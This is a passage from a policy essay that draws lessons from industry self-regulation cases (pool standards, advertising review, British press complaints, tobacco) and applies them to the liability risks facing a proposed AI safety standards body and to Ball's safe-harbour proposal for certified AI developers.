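A smaller association, the National Spa and Pool Institute, fared worse. In 1991 Shawn Meneely, a teenager in Washington state, dived from a board into a friend's pool, hit the sloping bottom and was paralysed. The institute's standard allowed that type of board on that type of pool. The institute had seen research suggesting that some divers could be badly hurt this way, but had not changed the standard. In 1998 a jury awarded $11 million and put 60% of the blame on the institute, which sought bankruptcy protection because of its $6.6 million share. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2000, reasoning that an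 association that takes on the job of setting safety standards must do it with reasonable care.

The verdict bankrupted the institute, but the jury was punishing it for a standard that had already failed. The institute's finances suffered much more than its authority did. It reorganised, and the industry kept writing pool standards, later under a different name.

Liability like this could discourage associations from writing standards at all, which would be a loss. Standards make parts interchangeable, encourage innovation and help industries avoid government regulation (Heidt 2010). But both associations lost over standards they had been given reason to reconsider, so the rulings also give associations a reason to keep their standards up to date. An association may instead draft its standards defensively. Crowell & Moring cite Responsible Care as a good example of how associations try to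 stop plaintiffs from using a standard against their members.

### People with complaints go to court

The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry created in 1971, hears complaints, mostly from competitors, that national advertisements in the United States are misleading. Under its procedures, it does not take cases about claims already in litigation, and it closes an open case if someone sues over the claims. A company that expects to lose can therefore avoid an NAD decision by taking the dispute to court.

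Few companies seem to do this, probably because a lawsuit is slower, more expensive and public, and can end in an injunction or damages. Courts have also sometimes helped the NAD. In 2007 a federal judge in New York paused a case between two vodka companies so that the NAD could give its opinion first. Even so, the rule means that the disputes in which companies have the most at stake tend to go to court instead of the NAD, though this has not visibly weakened it.

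Britain's Press Complaints Commission, which newspapers set up in 1991 and funded, did not survive. It could make a newspaper print a critical ruling, but it could not impose fines, award compensation or force anyone to hand over documents. In 2007 a reporter at the *News of the World* and a private investigator went to prison for intercepting voicemail messages. The commission investigated that year without questioning the editor, who had resigned, and found no evidence that the practice was more widespread.

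In July 2009 the *Guardian* revealed that the newspaper's owner had secretly paid a large sum to settle a victim's claim. The commission investigated again and concluded that nobody had misled it. Its chair also suggested that a lawyer for the victims had given Parliament false information. The lawyer sued for libel, and in 2010 the commission apologised and paid him £20,000.

The victims' lawsuits uncovered evidence that the commission had failed to find. Judges ordered the police to disclose notes they had seized from the investigator, and the notes implicated other journalists. The police opened a new investigation in January 2011. That July, after the *Guardian* reported that the newspaper had intercepted the messages of a murdered schoolgirl, the owner closed the paper and the commission withdrew its 2009 report. In March 2012 the commission agreed to close. A new body, the Independent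 Press Standards Organisation, replaced it in 2014 and can fine publishers up to £1 million.

In this case, the lawsuits exposed a body that had already failed. The commission had looked at the scandal twice and missed most of it, so the victims who sued were not abandoning a working complaints system in search of money. The commission could not have done much better with the powers it had, because the evidence was in police files and company emails that only a court could order anyone to produce.

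### A settlement replaces the industry's programme

On 4 January 1954 American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. Research had recently linked smoking to cancer. Although no law required it, the companies promised to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business", to cooperate with public health officials, and to pay for research through a new joint committee.

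For about 40 years the pledge did the companies very little harm. Smokers began suing in 1954, and the companies won almost every case. The research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, funded some respectable science but largely avoided asking whether smoking caused disease. In 1964 the companies also adopted a code meant to keep cigarette advertising away from young people.

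This changed in the 1990s, when leaked documents showed what the companies had known and the states sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. In November 1998 the largest manufacturers settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. They agreed to close the research council and the industry's lobbying organisation, stop using cartoons in advertisements, and end most outdoor advertising. Courts could enforce these terms, unlike those of the voluntary code.

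The federal government brought its own racketeering suit in 1999. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for half a century. She treated the Frank Statement, a pledge made more than 50 years earlier, as evidence of an early step in the scheme because it had promised objective research that the companies did not intend to support.

The suits ended the industry's programme but did not corrupt it. If Kessler was right, it was never a sincere attempt at self-regulation. The settlement may even have improved the companies' conduct, at least in advertising, by turning some of what they had pretended to do voluntarily into legal duties.

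### Why companies obey the National Advertising Division

The NAD cannot fine anyone, and its decisions are only recommendations. But if an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow a decision, the NAD can refer the case to the FTC. The FTC rarely sues over these referrals. More often, its inquiry leads the advertiser to return to the NAD and cooperate.

BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs the NAD, has generally reported that more than 90% of advertisers comply with its decisions, though it has an interest in reporting a high number. The figure depends largely on advertisers' promises to comply after losing and on competitors reporting those that break them. A case that closes because someone has sued produces no decision, so it presumably isn't counted. Still, competitors keep paying to bring cases, and they probably wouldn't if advertisers usually ignored the results.

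The system seems to work because deceptive advertising is illegal, and the FTC can act against it, whether or not the advertiser cooperates with the NAD. In the one-firm model, this ban is much more like a general duty than a penalty for broken pledges. An advertiser gains nothing by staying out, and the NAD offers it a cheaper way to settle a dispute that might otherwise go to court.

Radio is an example of what can happen when rules lose their legal backing. In 1926, after a court ruling, the attorney general decided that the government had no power to control which frequencies stations used. MacCarthy writes that the National Association of Broadcasters asked all 536 stations to promise to keep to their government-assigned wavelengths and hours. Only 150 agreed. Stations drowned one another out until Congress created a regulator the following year.

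Campbell's *Self-Regulation and the Media* (1999) reviews self-regulation in fields including broadcasting, news, films and video games, and concludes that it rarely achieves what its supporters claim but sometimes works as a supplement to government regulation. Campbell considered several factors important, including the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate, and measurable standards. The NAD does fairly well on all three, while the Press Complaints Commission did badly on most, since nobody believed that the government was about to regulate newspapers.

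### What an AI industry body could lose

The Frontier Model Forum has no known complaints procedure and little formal authority that a court could take away. A court could take away much more from a body that set and enforced standards, like the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create.

| Threat | Frontier Model Forum | A body that enforces standards |
|---|---|---|
| A court strikes down its rules | Has few binding rules, but competitors exchange information through it | High risk for limits on development, lower for safety tests |
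| It pays for a bad standard | Low risk while it only publishes good practice | Higher risk if it certifies developers and the public relies on it |
| People sue instead of complaining | They already have to | Could lose its most important cases |
| A settlement replaces its programme | A state could get stricter terms from a member | Same risk, unless the settlement adopts the body's standards |

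The Forum's most valuable asset is probably its members' willingness to tell one another about dangers in their models. The antitrust suit over a joint slowdown does not name the Forum as a defendant. But the broadcasters dropped standards that no court had ruled on, and lawyers might similarly advise AI companies to stop sharing safety information that is legal to share.

Enforcement makes an antitrust problem worse. MacCarthy explains that the NAB defended its code as voluntary, but the court treated it as a contractual obligation because the association could suspend stations that broke it. An AI standards body would have the same problem if it could expel a developer. FINRA, the founders' model, has a federal regulator above it, which gives its rules some protection from antitrust law. A body without such a regulator might be legally safest if it never punished anyone, but it would then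 be of little use.

Writing standards could also expose an AI body to negligence claims. A plaintiff would probably rely on *Snyder* and *Meneely*, and would have the best case if the body dominated the field, invited the public to trust its certificates and ignored evidence that a test was inadequate. Incident reports from developers would make the body more effective, but would also make it harder for it to claim that it did not know about a danger. A body operating in California could cite *N.N.V.* in its defence, but people could be injured in other states, and a court might find less scientific disagreement about a particular AI safeguard than there was about blood tests in 1984.

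Damages could easily exceed what a small nonprofit could pay. The federal law on standards bodies offers some protection in antitrust cases but none against negligence claims. The founders could buy insurance, if an insurer would cover them, or ask legislators for a rule like the one proposed in the *Snyder* dissent, which would shield standard-setters that acted in good faith from liability. That compromise seems reasonable for a body that publishes its evidence and lets outsiders challenge it, but it would be much harder to justify for one controlled by its own members.

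The body would also need a rule about complaints that are already in court. If it copied the NAD's rule, it would have to refuse many complaints about OpenAI's safety claims, since at least nine states are suing over them. If it heard complaints while the lawsuits continued, developers would hesitate to give it frank answers that a plaintiff might later obtain. It would probably do best with disputes that courts handle poorly, such as whether a developer ran a promised test when no one has yet been hurt.

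### Safe harbours for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one to audit it every year. In return, the developer would have a safe harbour from all tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

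The protection would not cover damage done by a model that escaped during testing, or a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. The commission could also revoke a private body's licence for negligence, and every developer under that body would then lose its protection. Ball included this rule to discourage companies from choosing the most lenient body.

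He opposes relying on lawsuits partly because judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first real standards, in whatever order the cases happened to arrive. He also argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, whose suppliers are generally not liable for their customers' crimes. Lawsuits are also an inefficient way to help victims, who receive only about half of what defendants pay, whereas a federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85%.

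California considered a similar idea in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In an early version, the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and developers could have used certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee that year and does not appear to have become law before the two-year session ended in August 2026. No legislature is known to have adopted Ball's plan either.

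Critics object that a safe harbour removes the pressure that makes self-regulation work. They would be right if the certifier were too unlikely to notice a skipped precaution. Suppose a precaution costs a developer 10. Without a safe harbour, a developer that skips it has a 50% chance of paying damages of 25, an expected loss of 12.5, so it takes the precaution. With a safe harbour, the developer risks only losing its protection, which would also cost it 25, if the certifier notices. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected loss is 5, and the developer skips the precaution. The certifier would need more than a 40% chance of noticing to change that.

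The plan therefore depends on the quality of the audits, and the record of outside certification in the chemical industry is not encouraging. Developers would also choose their own certifier, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Ball's remedy is to revoke the certifier's licence, which would punish careful developers along with careless ones. He calls revocation a blunt instrument for serious misconduct. A government might hesitate to use it if two or three of the country's leading AI companies relied on the same certifier.

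A safe harbour could also keep information from the public. If a judge dismisses a suit because the developer has a certificate, the case never reaches discovery. The British newspapers' self-regulatory body twice found little wrong, and the truth came out largely because victims could still sue.

The plan limits the threat of lawsuits, but it also uses that threat. Developers have a reason to seek certification only if they fear the claims it would block, and those that refuse to join remain exposed to them. That fear may be modest at present, because negligence claims over misuse are hard to prove. If courts rarely hold developers liable for misuse, a safe harbour would remove little useful pressure but also give developers little reason to join.

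Ball limits the safe harbour to tort, so a state could still sue a certified developer under consumer protection law for misleading the public about its safety pledges. Victims of misuse could no longer sue certified developers for negligence, where a pledge's wording matters much less. Developers would therefore still have a legal reason to make vague pledges, unless the certifiers' standards made the pledges less important.

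Ball also suggests milder versions. The safe harbour could apply only below a damage threshold, such as $500 million, or certification could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. A presumption would preserve more of the pressure, because a certified developer would still have to worry about what its internal records might contain. Ball expects some companies would then decline to join.
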